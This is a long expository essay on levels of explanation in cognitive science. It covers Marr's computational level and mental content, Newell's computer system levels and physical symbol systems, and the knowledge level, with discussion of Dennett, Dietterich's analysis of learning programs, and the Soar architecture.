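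### The same filter in an eye and an ear

In 1991 Martin Davies, a philosopher who sides with Burge, described two physically identical components, one in a visual system and the other in an auditory one. Egan, who credits him with the example, calls them the visex and the audex. In her telling, the visex works out features of surfaces from binocular disparity, and the audex works out properties of sounds. Davies used the case to argue against individualism, but Egan uses it to support her own view, since surgeons could swap the two components without changing how either creature behaves. Her later version uses Marr's filter in place of the visex.

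In the eye, the six numbers given earlier are the brightness at neighbouring points, and the change of sign marks a jump in brightness. In the ear, the same numbers could be the loudness of neighbouring pitches, and the change of sign would mark the pitch at which a band of noise begins.

For Burge, the two filters' states have different contents because different things normally cause them. A theory that classifies states by content must then classify them differently, although one repair manual would serve for both filters. The case is less of a problem for Segal than it first seems, because his narrow contents have to be the same in physically identical people, and here the identical parts belong to different wholes. Later stages use the filters' outputs differently, so by his own principle the contents can differ too.

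Egan's view gives the simplest description of the filter. The copies in the eye and the ear compute the same function, and only the gloss changes, from "jump in brightness" to "jump in loudness". But this description depends on reading the voltages as the same numbers in both copies. If the ear's input voltages rose with the logarithm of loudness, the same circuit would be filtering logarithms in the ear and plain intensities in the eye, much as the calculator that adds can also be read as multiplying. So to say which quantity the circuit filters, we have to look at what produces its input.

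On Shagrir's account, the two filters compute the same function for different reasons. The filter in the eye computes it because sharp changes of brightness often come from the boundaries of objects, which has nothing to do with hearing. Since Marr's top level includes the reasons, the swapped part has one mechanism and two computational theories. I find this account the most faithful to Marr's text, and it is compatible with Egan's later view.

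### Level 1.5

In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a level between Marr's top two, which he called level 1.5. An account at this level states what information a system draws on to compute a function, without giving the steps. A toy language invented by another philosopher, Gareth Evans, shows what this level adds. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both compute the same function from sentences to meanings, but they draw on different information. The difference would show if they forgot something, because the second speaker would lose ten sentences at once by forgetting one word.

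Marr and Poggio's two stereo algorithms are the reverse case. Their steps differ, but both draw on the two facts about surfaces that justify the uniqueness and continuity rules. A level 1.5 account can therefore be true of both. It is also more informative than a specification of the function, since a device could compute the same function from a huge table of stored answers without drawing on either fact.

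Level 1.5 seems to ascribe content, because it specifies information about surfaces. But in the transplant case, the copies of the filter in the eye and the ear would draw on information about light and sound respectively, even though they are internally identical. Egan allows that assumptions about the world are built into a mechanism only in the sense that the mechanism succeeds where they are true. Evidence like the forgotten word can show that one internal state produces many answers, but not what that state is about.

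### What Marr's method would need

Marr's method justifies ascribing content only if his explanation of why a function suits its task requires the content itself, and not just the correlations behind it. Such a need would show most clearly in cases of error. In dim light, a shadow may trigger the response that an object's boundary usually causes, even though the filter has computed its function correctly. A theorist who mentions only correlations can report that shadows sometimes cause the response too, but to call the response a mistake, the theorist must hold that it is supposed to occur when a boundary is present.

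Egan agrees that the system misrepresents the shadow, but she takes the standard of success from the task the theorist set out to explain. Burge needs the standard to be a fact about the viewer that would hold even if nobody had ever studied vision. Marr's method supports Burge only if the viewer has the task whether or not anyone studies it. That is plausible for seeing, since an animal that mistakes the edge of a cliff for a shadow may die.

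The method would also have to pick one content from several candidates. A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, and the state behind the snap could represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. Egan thinks that no natural relation favours one of these and that theorists choose according to what they want to explain. Whether a theory needs to ascribe content may also depend partly on the process it describes. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, argues that content isn't needed to classify states in processes that are closed off from the rest of what a person knows, but is needed where any piece of knowledge might be relevant. Early vision, which Marr thought could mostly work from the image alone, is a closed-off process.

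Still, the way the visual system uses its states can rule out some candidate contents. In the later stereo algorithm, rough depths guide the turning of the eyes. If a rough depth is wrong, the eyes turn by the wrong amount and the fine marks don't line up. Because this failure occurs in the viewer and not in a theorist's description, it gives a reason to say that the state is about depth rather than brightness. It would not distinguish depth from some other property that lined up the marks equally well in a world with different optics. On this evidence, Marr's method can justify contents only as specific as the system's use of them.

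## Newell's computer system levels

Newell started from digital computers, whose levels engineers had designed and documented in manuals and component catalogues, whereas Marr had to work out what the visual system computes before he could describe it at his top level. In his 1980 address, Newell reviewed the computer levels so that he could add another, the knowledge level, above them. The new level had to be a level in the same sense as the others, so he first had to define what a level is.

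The lowest level is the device level, which concerns the physics of a single component, such as the electrons in a transistor. The circuit level describes currents and voltages in components wired together. The logic level describes the processing of bits and has two sublevels. Logic circuits process single bits, while register-transfer systems process bit vectors, which are rows of bits that move together between registers (small stores inside the processor) and units such as adders. The program level, or symbol level, is above the logic level and describes data structures and the processes that operate on them. The configuration level describes a computer as a set of processors, memories and switches, and covers only how much data flows between them. Newell drew the configuration level to one side because it lies directly above both the symbol level and the register-transfer level.

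Newell defined a level by its medium, its components and two kinds of law. The components process the medium. Composition laws govern how components combine into systems, and behaviour laws govern how the behaviour of a system depends on its components and structure. He filled in the scheme for two of the levels:

| | Register-transfer level | Symbol level |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | A digital system | A computer |
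| Medium | Rows of bits | Symbols and the expressions they form |
| Components | Registers, and units such as adders | Memories, and operations on their contents |
| Composition laws | Transfer paths between components | Designation and association |
| Behaviour laws | Operations of logic on the bits | Sequential interpretation of a program |

A transfer path is a connection along which a bit vector can move. Designation is the relation between a symbol and what the symbol gives the machine access to, such as a place in memory. Sequential interpretation means that the machine carries out a program's instructions one after another.

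### One instruction, level by level

Suppose a processor has two registers, A and B, which contain 2 and 3, and the next instruction in its program is to add B to A.

Very little happens at the configuration level. The processor fetches one instruction, perhaps 16 bits long, from the main memory. An instruction to subtract would look the same at this level. Newell accepted that this level lacks a full set of behaviour laws.

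At the symbol level, the instruction is an expression that contains a symbol for adding and symbols for A and B. The machine interprets the expression by performing the addition, and A then contains 5.

*Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) describes this interpretation at the register-transfer level. One register holds the address of the next instruction. The processor copies the bit vector at that address into another register and decodes it. One part of the vector selects the operation, and the rest locates what to operate on. In this example, the decoded bits open the paths from A and B to the adder, which receives 0010 and 0011 and sends 0101 back to A. The processor then repeats the cycle with the next instruction.

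At the logic-circuit level, a small circuit called a flip-flop stores each bit of a register and changes only when the processor's clock ticks. The adder has no memory, and its gates work column by column, as in the pocket calculator. The second column from the right produces a carry.

At the circuit level, that carry is a voltage that climbs from near 0 to near 3 volts. On the way it passes between 1 and 2 volts, where it is neither a 0 nor a 1 by the calculator's convention. The clock ticks slowly enough for the voltage to settle, so these intermediate values never reach a register. At the device level, a voltage on one terminal of a transistor draws electrons into a thin channel in the silicon, letting current flow.

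The vocabulary changes sharply between levels. At the circuit level, voltages vary continuously and currents flow in every part of the circuit at once, while at higher levels bits take discrete values and a program runs its steps in order.

### What the levels share

Newell nevertheless found four features common to all these levels:

1. A specification of a system at one level completely determines its behaviour at that level, given its starting state and its inputs.
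2. The behaviour of the whole results from the local effects of the components, each of which processes the medium at its own inputs.
3. The immense variety of behaviour comes from structure, that is, from the many ways of assembling a few types of component.
4. The medium is passive and stays as it is until a component changes it.

The adder, for example, responds only to the vectors at its inputs, whatever the rest of the program is doing. The adder and the decoder are made of the same types of gate. The 2 in register A stays there unless an instruction changes it. The knowledge level departs from this pattern, and Newell admitted that it would stretch the notion of a system level.

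A programmer can learn from the manual what the add instruction does, and a hardware designer can work it out from the registers and paths. The manual gives the autonomous definition of the symbol level, and the registers and paths give the reduced definition. Newell required the two to agree, but in practice they can differ. If the manual gives 16 as the result of 15 + 1 but the registers hold only four bits, register A will contain 0, and the manual or the circuit will have to be corrected.

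Newell used "architecture" for the register-transfer system that creates a machine language and makes it run as the manual describes. Newell and colleagues extend the term to people, for whom it means the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behaviour. Neural circuits take the place of register transfers. Pylyshyn's functional architecture is a related idea. Newell and colleagues say that an architecture's effects on behaviour are hard to see because the programs that run on it overlay them.

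Each level allows many versions, and any version of one level can support any version of the next. Most circuits are electrical, but Newell noted that some are fluidic, meaning they work by the flow of a fluid. So multiple realizability holds between each level and the next, not just between the top and the bottom.

### Errors, limits and technology

Newell called the levels approximations because errors at one level can disrupt the levels above it, as the calculator's weak battery did. In *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he also distinguished strong levels from weak ones, as West and Shaeen (2022) explain in *From Neurons to Culture*. A strong level is state-determined, meaning that the system's present state, described at that level, is enough to predict what it does next. At a weak level, some of the behaviour depends on lower levels even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, two programs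 that share a printer may print in either order, depending on small differences in circuit speed. West and Shaeen say that engineers design computers to have strong levels and that levels in nature are typically weaker. They consider it an open question how strong a level must be to count as one. The first of the four shared features is therefore an ideal that computers come close to but that a brain might fall well short of.

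Newell also required each level to have a technology, meaning that people can routinely build a system from its specification at that level, within limits of time and cost. Design rules often express those limits. A fan-out limit caps the number of gates one gate can drive, and a stack-depth limit caps the number of unfinished procedures a program can have waiting. Near such limits, design stops being routine and becomes problem solving. Systems that are too complicated require invention, which the technology does not cover.

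Newell held that engineers can't add levels between the existing ones at will, because nature "has a say in whether a technology can exist".

### Physical symbol systems

Newell and his longtime collaborator Herbert Simon had already described the symbol level in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that produces a collection of expressions that changes over time. Expressions are structures made of symbols, and symbols are physical patterns. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

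An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. The instruction to add B to A is one example.

Newell and Simon added five further requirements:

- A symbol can designate any expression whatsoever.
- Some expression designates each process of which the machine is capable.
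- The machine has processes that can create any expression and modify it in arbitrary ways.
- Expressions last until something changes or deletes them.
- The number of expressions that the system can hold is essentially unbounded.

A circuit that can only add numbers fails the second requirement because it has no expressions for its own operations. General-purpose computers nearly meet all five requirements, although their memories are finite.

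The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organized to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon intended this as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease, and accepted that it could be false. Newell's account of the symbol level needs only the definition of a physical symbol system, so a computer would have a symbol level even if intelligence turned out to require something else.

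Designation is Newell and Simon's account of how a pattern comes to be about something. It works well for a place in memory or a valve that a controller can open, but less well for the number two, which a machine can't affect. The machine's behaviour depends directly only on the pattern that someone has paired with the number. Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980) defines symbols by their role in such a system, and treats it as a further hypothesis that these include the symbols people use every day.

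Anderson and Perlis (2002), in *Symbol Systems*, worry that this makes the notion of a symbol too broad, since almost any physical thing could be one. They discuss Genghis, a six-legged robot built by Rodney Brooks. Genghis has two numbers for each leg, its horizontal and vertical positions. A controller keeps adding up the six horizontal numbers and sends the total to every leg, so if one leg swings forward, all the legs get a signal to move back slightly. Anderson and Perlis grant that these numbers represent the legs' positions, but think it more natural to describe them as causally coupled to the legs than as symbols that denote something.

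### Can a description at a level fail?

Their worry bears on Newell's argument that levels are real, which depends on some systems having no description at a given level. Every object has a mass, so we can always ignore how an object looks and consider only its mass. Newell called this kind of abstraction optional because it applies to everything. We can't treat every circuit as a logic circuit in the same way. A radio amplifier's output voltage varies continuously with the sound, passing through the ranges that count as 0, as 1 and as neither, and no part of the amplifier acts as a gate. In the 1981 technical report of the address, Newell made the same point about a higher level, since an arbitrary register-transfer system need not have a symbol level. He was a realist about levels because each one applies only to a special class of the systems describable at the level below, and we can't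 assume beforehand that any physical system belongs to that class.

The argument is a good reply to people who think of levels as points of view. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), for example, treats knowledge gained from a systems approach as one perspective on the world, not as an objective property of regions of space and time. But the logic-level perspective leads to bad predictions about a radio amplifier, and it works for an adder because of how the adder is built.

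This reply assumes that we fix the meaning of the voltages in advance. Otherwise an observer could describe the amplifier as producing any sequence of bits, by choosing a bit for each voltage as it occurs. Such a reading would predict nothing about the next voltage. Newell's definition of a level excludes it, because the behaviour laws have to determine what the system does from its components, starting state and inputs. If we let the reading vary freely, or count every internal state as a symbol, no description could turn out to be wrong and the argument would no longer work.

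Even with a fixed reading, the possibility of failure isn't enough for realism. Suppose an airline accepts cabin bags up to 55 centimetres long. Most objects don't qualify, and anyone can check a particular suitcase with a tape measure. But the airline invented the category, and another airline could choose 50 centimetres. A description that can fail isn't trivial, but people may still have chosen the classes it distinguishes for their own convenience.

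Newell's point about technology helps more here. The airline can change its limit whenever it likes, but engineers can't make a new level work by deciding to have one. The logic level works because of a physical fact about gates. A gate that receives a slightly weak 1, say 2.2 volts, can put out a signal close to either the full 3 volts or 0, so small errors don't build up as a signal passes through thousands of gates. Any civilization that tried to build large circuits from unreliable parts would have reason to discover this. Together, the two arguments make a reasonable case that system levels are ways matter can be organized. The case is weakest for the configuration level, which Newell described as nearly a pure level of abstraction.

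Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, defend Newell on pragmatist grounds. They link the reality of a general concept to its practical effects, and infer that the reality of a level depends on context. This seems weaker than Newell's 1990 claim, which they quote, that a system level is "a property of nature". The two views are compatible if the context is physical. For example, an adder has a logic level only while its power supply keeps the voltages in the right ranges, whether or not anyone is using it.

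Young and West also point out that Newell's evidence came from engineered machines. To extend his levels to brains, he relied on Simon's parable of two watchmakers. One builds each watch in a single run and loses the unfinished watch whenever he is interrupted, while the other builds stable sub-assemblies and loses very little. Simon used the parable to explain why evolution tends to produce hierarchies, and it gives some reason to expect brains to have stable parts within parts. But a sub-assembly in a watch has no medium or laws of behaviour of its own, so the parable gives much less reason to expect a symbol level.

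Realism about levels also leaves open which description at a level is correct. Suppose an engineer swaps the convention for the four-bit adder, so that a high voltage is a 0 and a low voltage is a 1. The voltages that stood for 0010 and 0011 now stand for 1101 and 1100, which are 13 and 12, and the output stands for 1010, which is 10. The circuit still follows a simple rule, which is to add the two inputs plus 1 and subtract 16 if the total is too big for four bits. In this case, 13 + 12 + 1 is 26, and 26 − 16 is 10. The rule holds for every pair of inputs, so both descriptions fit the circuit.

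Newell's argument gives good reason to believe that the circuit has a logic level, but no reason to prefer "it adds" to "it adds and then adds one". To choose between them, we would have to look outside the adder, perhaps at the device that fills its registers. Newell accepted that his levels describe a machine and not its surroundings. He noted, for example, that there is no register-transfer description of the aeroplane that carries an airborne computer.

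## Newell's knowledge level

Newell's levels up to the symbol level describe the inside of a computer. The knowledge level, which he added above them, describes a system by what it knows about its surroundings and what it is trying to achieve. People use such descriptions all the time. In one of Newell's examples, someone waiting at a restaurant is puzzled by a friend's absence, because the friend knows where the restaurant is and said she would come.

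Newell complained that researchers in artificial intelligence used the word "knowledge" loosely, to mean whatever a representation has. They had a clearer idea of a representation, as a data structure together with the procedures that use it, but they tended to treat the ability to find a good one as a kind of magic. A recent survey of researchers in the area drew about eighty replies, with no consensus on any substantive question, and one respondent called standard practice "the scandal of AI". Newell thought a definition of knowledge would help.

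### An agent with two goals

Newell's knowledge level hypothesis is that a distinct computer system level exists immediately above the symbol level, with knowledge as its medium and the principle of rationality as its behaviour law. Because he believed that levels exist in nature, he accepted that this claim could be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew".

A system at the knowledge level is an agent with knowledge, a set of goals, and a body that can act on the environment. A goal is itself knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. Philosophers traditionally reserve the word "knowledge" for beliefs that are true and justified, but Newell followed artificial intelligence practice in allowing knowledge to be mistaken.

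According to the principle of rationality, an agent that knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals will select that action. To select an action here means only to add it to a set of candidates. Newell added two auxiliary principles:

- Equipotence of acceptable actions: if two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both.
- Preference of joint goal satisfaction: if each of two goals has its own set of selected actions, the agent keeps only the actions that are in both sets.

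Suppose Maya wants to get to her office by nine on a rainy morning and stay dry. She knows the following about her four possible actions.

| Action | Reaches the office by nine | Keeps her dry |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | yes | no |
| Take the bus | yes | yes |
| Take a taxi | yes | yes |
| Stay at home | no | yes |

The main principle and equipotence lead Maya to select walking, the bus and the taxi for the first goal, and the bus, the taxi and staying at home for the second. Joint satisfaction leaves only the bus and the taxi. We can predict that she will take one of them, but not which. Newell pointed out that general goals, such as keeping costs down, often settle such ties. If she also wants to spend no more than £3, and only the taxi costs more than that, she will take the bus.

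The prediction depends on what Maya knows, even if what she knows is false. If the bus drivers are on strike and she hasn't heard, she still selects the bus, although she can't take it. Once she hears about the strike, each of her remaining actions achieves only two of her three goals. The principles then don't predict which action she selects, unless we also know which goals she cares about most.

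Newell was willing to add preferences between goals, and rules for acting under uncertainty such as calculating expected values. Economists and decision theorists had already explored these extensions, and he thought that none of them would produce a principle that always determines the action. A theorist can get a definite answer by assuming that the agent has complete preferences for every possible situation. Newell thought this defeated the purpose, because the preferences would then specify the actions directly, leaving no role for the agent's knowledge of how to reach its goals.

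### Four departures from the other levels

The knowledge level lacks four features that the lower levels share. Newell called these differences surprises, but thought the knowledge level was still a system level in an extended sense.

At the lower levels, variety in behaviour comes from variety in structure, but an agent has almost no structure. Every agent has the same few parts, connected in the same way, and there are no composition laws for building complex agents out of simple ones. Agents differ only in what they know, what they want and what their bodies can do. There is no limit on how much an agent knows, and no notion of how it stores its knowledge.

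A lower-level system behaves as it does because each component processes its own inputs, whereas an agent's behaviour follows from a single principle, the principle of rationality, that applies to the agent as a whole. Newell compared this with Fermat's principle in optics, that light takes the quickest path between two points. Fermat's principle gives the right path without describing a mechanism. Unlike Fermat's principle, the principle of rationality selects the options that the agent knows will lead to its goals, rather than the best option.

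At levels below the knowledge level, the medium is a passive physical structure. An engineer can point to the register that holds a row of bits, and a programmer can point to the memory cells that hold an expression. Nobody can point to an agent's knowledge in this way, because it depends on processes as well as stored structures.

A complete description at a lower level determines what the system will do, but a description at the knowledge level often does not. Newell called this radical incompleteness, because entire ranges of behaviour may have no description at the knowledge level. He illustrated it with Frank Stockton's short story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A king catches his daughter's lover and makes him choose between two identical doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a lady whom he will marry. The princess finds out which is which, and discovers that the lady is her chief rival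 in beauty. In the arena she nods towards one of the doors, and her lover goes to it. The story ends with the question of what was behind it.

The princess knows everything that bears on her choice. Suppose she wants her lover to live and also wants him not to marry her rival. The lady's door satisfies only the first goal and the tiger's only the second, so more knowledge would not help her. Newell commented that the dilemma belongs to the princess and not to the scientist who describes her. She resolved it, but it doesn't follow that anyone could describe how she did so at the knowledge level.

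### Is the definition of knowledge circular?

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent such that the agent's behaviour can be computed by the principle of rationality. This looks circular because the principle itself mentions knowledge, but Newell answered that the principle works like an equation that knowledge has to satisfy. The equation *x* = 6 − *x* has *x* on both sides, but its solution is *x* = 3. Similarly, an observer who knows an agent's behaviour, possible actions and environment can look for a combination of knowledge and goals that makes the principle true of the agent.

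The more serious difficulty is that this equation has too many solutions. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, imagines an agent called Garfield, who walks to a refrigerator, opens it and consumes the lasagna, meat loaf and milk inside. We would say he was hungry and knew the refrigerator contained food, but his behaviour would be just as rational if his goal was to weigh as much as possible, or if he believed the refrigerator would explode unless he ate everything in it. An observer can always choose some ascription of goals and knowledge that fits past behaviour. Dietterich says observers have to use their own knowledge of the world to find the most plausible one.

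The definition therefore needs an added requirement that the ascribed beliefs and goals predict new behavior. If we put a plate of lasagna across the room from the refrigerator, a hungry Garfield will eat it, but a Garfield who only fears explosions will leave it alone. An observer who invents a new belief after every surprise never risks being wrong and learns nothing from the ascription. Newell could accept this requirement, because he valued the level for the predictions it makes possible.

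### The observer and the agent

Newell drew a diagram of an observer looking at an agent. The observer ascribes knowledge *K* and goals *G* to the agent. Physically, the agent has only a symbol system, *S*, which selects its actions as if it had *K* and *G*. The observer is also an agent, and its knowledge includes *K*, *G* and the fact that they belong to the other agent. But physically, the observer too has only a symbol system, *S′*, which works out what an agent with *K* and *G* would do. The two systems can run at the same time without any physical structure being the knowledge *K*.

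Maya's neighbour can predict what she will do without a theory of how her brain works. He can see the rain and he knows about the buses, so he imagines having her goals and works out what he would do. His own symbol system does the calculation, but he doesn't carry out the resulting action. Newell thought this explained why people find the knowledge level so natural. The observer mostly ascribes knowledge of an environment that he can see too. The method fails when the two systems would reach different conclusions from the same facts.

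The observer's knowledge also seems to need someone to ascribe it, and so on without end. This regress is harmless if an ascription is true because *S* behaves as *K* and *G* predict, since *S* behaves that way whether or not anyone observes it.

### Why no finite structure is the knowledge

At the lower levels, the medium of one level is a specialized use of the medium below. For example, a bit is a range of voltages. Newell argued that knowledge, by contrast, can't be a set of expressions in *S*, because no finite structure can contain everything an agent knows about the world.

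Newell's example was a chess position. A player who wants to win might ask whether the queen can take the pawn now, on the next move, if the bishop moved, or if the rook were lost. Such questions have no obvious end, and an intelligent player could act on the answer to any of them. A complete list of the player's knowledge would have an entry for every combination of a goal, an action and a state of the world, and Newell thought the list would have to be infinite.

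One objection is that the player and the position are both finite. Newell replied that an observer who knows nothing of the player's processing cannot set a limit in advance on what the player might work out. This doesn't establish that there is no limit, and a machine with a finite memory has only finitely many states. But Newell needs only a weaker claim. A pocket calculator can do only finitely many additions, but it computes each answer when someone presses the keys and doesn't store a list of them. Similarly, an agent's knowledge corresponds at the symbol level to data structures together with the processes that use them, and Newell's argument about chess shows at least why the data structures alone are not enough.

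### Knowledge without access

Newell held that an agent whose data structures are sentences in a logic knows everything that follows from those sentences. On this view, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can always force a win, because the rules determine the answer. Philosophers had given up similar proposals because people don't know all the consequences of what they know.

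Newell kept the proposal because he regarded the knowledge level as an approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of numbers. It works badly for predicting whether people will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will deduce from unfamiliar axioms in a short time. Newell conceded that people can dodge any difficulty by calling a theory an approximation. His defence was that the symbol level provides a second approximation by describing how an agent searches for the consequences it needs. This defence is good for a program whose symbol level we understand, but weaker for people. In everyday life we mix the two levels, assuming that people use what they know but also that they forget things and think less well under stress.

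Newell summed up the relation between knowledge and representation in the slogan "Representation = Knowledge + Access". A representation makes a body of knowledge available for choosing actions, and getting at different parts of that knowledge takes different amounts of computation. One puzzle he mentions shows how much these amounts can vary. The task is to cover a chessboard that is missing two opposite corner squares with dominoes that each cover two squares. Someone who represents the task as all the ways of laying down dominoes faces a hopeless search. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and the task is impossible because every domino covers one square of each colour. The colour count follows from the layout of the board, so at the knowledge level an agent that knows the layout already knows that the task is impossible, and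 representing the task by domino placements or by colour counts changes only its access to that knowledge.

Newell used the same distinction to sort research in artificial intelligence. He thought the medical program MYCIN contributed mainly to the knowledge level, because it captured what experts know but processed it with familiar methods. Hans Berliner's improvements to his backgammon program contributed mainly to the symbol level, because they changed how the program evaluated positions without adding to what anyone knew about the game.

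### McCarthy on logic

John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence, and Pat Hayes had drawn a similar distinction in 1969. They separated epistemological adequacy, which concerns whether a representation can express the relevant facts, from heuristic adequacy, which concerns whether a system can use it to solve problems. Newell conceded that they might see much of his theory as a refinement of their own, but he disagreed with McCarthy about logic. He thought that scientists need logic to analyse what knowledge a representation contains, but that an agent may do better with another representation. When he publicly told McCarthy that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge and not for reasoning by agents, McCarthy flatly denied it.

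Newell discussed one of McCarthy's puzzles to show the difference. A program learns that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number, and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number. A simple logical treatment lets the program replace "Mike's number" with "Mary's number" everywhere, which wrongly implies that Pat knows Mary's number. Newell proposed that the program should instead contain a model of Pat as an agent with its own data structures. The model stores a number for Mike, but this does not determine whether it stores one for Mary.

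Newell acknowledged that the solution becomes harder if the program learns only that Pat knows either Mike's number or his address, because no single model of Pat's memory represents this. He replied that the same problem arises if we know only that a box is red or blue inside, and that the program would need a description of the model. But such a description must be able to express "or", which logic does well. So Newell was right that the puzzle doesn't force an agent to reason entirely in logic, but the harder version gives McCarthy a reason to want at least some logic.

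### Dennett and the reality of the level

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls his own version of this idea the intentional stance. As Young and West quote him, we treat an object as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to describe exactly the same class of systems, but he noted that Dennett didn't explain in detail how the higher description reduces to the lower one. He also read Dennett as saying that a stance belongs to the person who takes it, and disagreed, because he held that the knowledge level exists whether or not anyone uses it.

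Newell argued that the lower levels are real because many systems lack them. A radio amplifier, for example, has no logic level. This argument is harder to apply to the knowledge level, because an observer can always find some knowledge and goals that fit past behaviour. Newell's realism works only if such ascriptions keep predicting new behaviour, without constant repair, for some systems and not others. Another difficulty is that the logic level depends on gates that restore weak signals, and no component of an agent does the same for rationality. In a passage of *Unified Theories of Cognition* that Young and West quote, Newell insisted that there is "nothing special about the knowledge level, in any foundational or philosophical sense", which is hard to reconcile with his four surprises. The evidence supports the view that having a knowledge level is closer to a matter of degree, and that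 a system has one to the extent that its processes keep finding the actions that its knowledge supports.

In his Oxford thesis, *Representation and Rationality*, the philosopher David Kirsh (1983) defended a stronger realism about knowledge. He considered the objection that knowledge is only relative to an observer, because ascribing it depends on a subjective manual for interpreting behaviour. He proposed robustness as the test of whether something is real, and argued that knowledge states can be as robust as any states in science. He did not infer that each piece of knowledge corresponds to a sentence in an inner language. He held that what a system knows limits which processes it could be using, but that there is no simple way to work out from this how it uses its knowledge.

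Even if knowledge is real, its content still needs explaining. Newell admitted that the knowledge level assumes aboutness, the property of being about something, without explaining it. He expected the explanation to come partly from the symbol level, where symbols designate things outside the system, and partly from the lower-level mechanisms that make designation possible. Maya's neighbour can say that Maya knows about the bus, and point to the bus, without explaining what connects a state in her head to it. Newell's account of designation would appeal to how her behaviour depends on the bus.

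### Learning programs that gain no knowledge

If an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows, some programs that appear to learn gain no knowledge. Dietterich made this precise by asking what a program would do with unlimited time and memory before each action. A program learns at the knowledge level only if the knowledge we would ascribe to it under those conditions changes.

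One of Dietterich's examples is a program that decides whether it is safe to stack one object on another. The program starts with a slow but complete theory of the subject. In training, it is given an object with a volume of 3 and a density of 2 on top of one with a volume of 5 and a density of 4. It proves from its theory that this is safe, then generalizes the proof into a quick rule: the upper object's volume times its density (here 6) must be less than the lower object's (here 20). The program becomes much faster, but with enough time it could have given the same answers before training. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning.

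The programming language Prolog stores facts and rules and answers questions by deduction. If a user tells Prolog that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it can deduce that Socrates is mortal, but not that Homer is. Once the user adds that Homer is a man, it can deduce that Homer is mortal too. Prolog has gained knowledge, and the principle of rationality predicts its answers both before and after the addition.

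The program ID3 learns to classify objects from examples. After seeing one small red square labelled "pretty", it calls every object pretty, including a large black circle. After seeing a large black square labelled "ugly", it calls red things pretty and black things ugly, including the circle. Sorting the objects by size would have fitted the examples equally well. The second example contradicts what ID3 knew, and the principle of rationality does not determine how an agent should revise its knowledge. To predict ID3's answers, Dietterich had to turn to the symbol level, where the program prefers the smallest decision tree that fits the examples.

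Newell could accept the result about stacking, since the program has gained access rather than knowledge. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who proves a new theorem from familiar axioms has learned nothing at the knowledge level, though Newell's slogan clearly describes what she has gained. ID3 is a more serious problem, because learning general rules from examples is an important part of intelligence and the principle of rationality doesn't cover it. Newell could classify ID3 as another case of radical incompleteness, but that would not provide a standard for learning well. Dietterich suggested either developing a principle of plausible reasoning, perhaps from probability theory, or asking in which environments a given learning method works.

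Whether a system learns at the knowledge level can also depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. The program LEX solves calculus integrals, at first by slow exhaustive search, and learns which steps to try. The whole program gains no knowledge, because with unlimited time it could already solve the same problems. But its store of search advice, treated as a separate system, gains knowledge because it starts empty. We therefore have to specify a system before asking what it knows, though this doesn't make knowledge unreal.

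### Soar

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built the architecture Soar, which learns by a single mechanism called chunking. Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if–then rules. If the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets a subgoal to resolve it. When it succeeds, it creates a new rule that links the relevant features of the situation to the result, so that it can avoid the same impasse next time. Dietterich pointed out that chunking on its own only speeds up what Soar could already do, so it produces only symbol-level learning.

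Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell (1987), in *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar*, showed that chunking could also store new facts, in simple tests of recognition and recall. A new rule normally includes every condition that its result depended on, so a rule that Soar formed while looking at an object would apply only when the object was in view, and Soar couldn't use it to recall the object later. They had Soar reconstruct the object for itself, using what it perceived only to guide the search. Chunking ignores preferences that only make a search more efficient, so the new rule doesn't require the object to be present. Dietterich accepted that this was learning at the knowledge level, but of the kind found in Prolog rather than in ID3.

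*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) uses the knowledge level to define intelligence. A system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system, which uses all the knowledge it has. The paper distinguishes intelligence from generality, which is the range of goals, knowledge and interactions with the environment that a system can have. For example, a lift that always goes to the floor whose button someone has pressed may use all its knowledge, but it has very little. No physical system with limited resources can be perfectly intelligent over a wide range of goals.

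By this standard, they found that Soar adequately handled knowledge of how to act, but they had significant questions about its memory for past events and its knowledge of facts about the world, mainly because it could learn only through chunking.

### Open-ended tasks and Newell's later reflections

Kirsh also doubted that research at the knowledge level could succeed everywhere. A well-defined task, such as vision or muscular coordination, strictly limits how any system could perform it, so researchers can work out what knowledge it requires. But nobody can list in advance the knowledge needed to deliberate about what to do, because almost anything might turn out to be relevant. Newell used his infinite table to show why knowledge isn't a stored structure, whereas Kirsh thought the open-endedness of such tasks limits what a theorist can find out. The approach still had considerable influence.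 In *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, Kirsh (1991) included among the field's basic issues the assumption that core research should begin with theories at the knowledge level.

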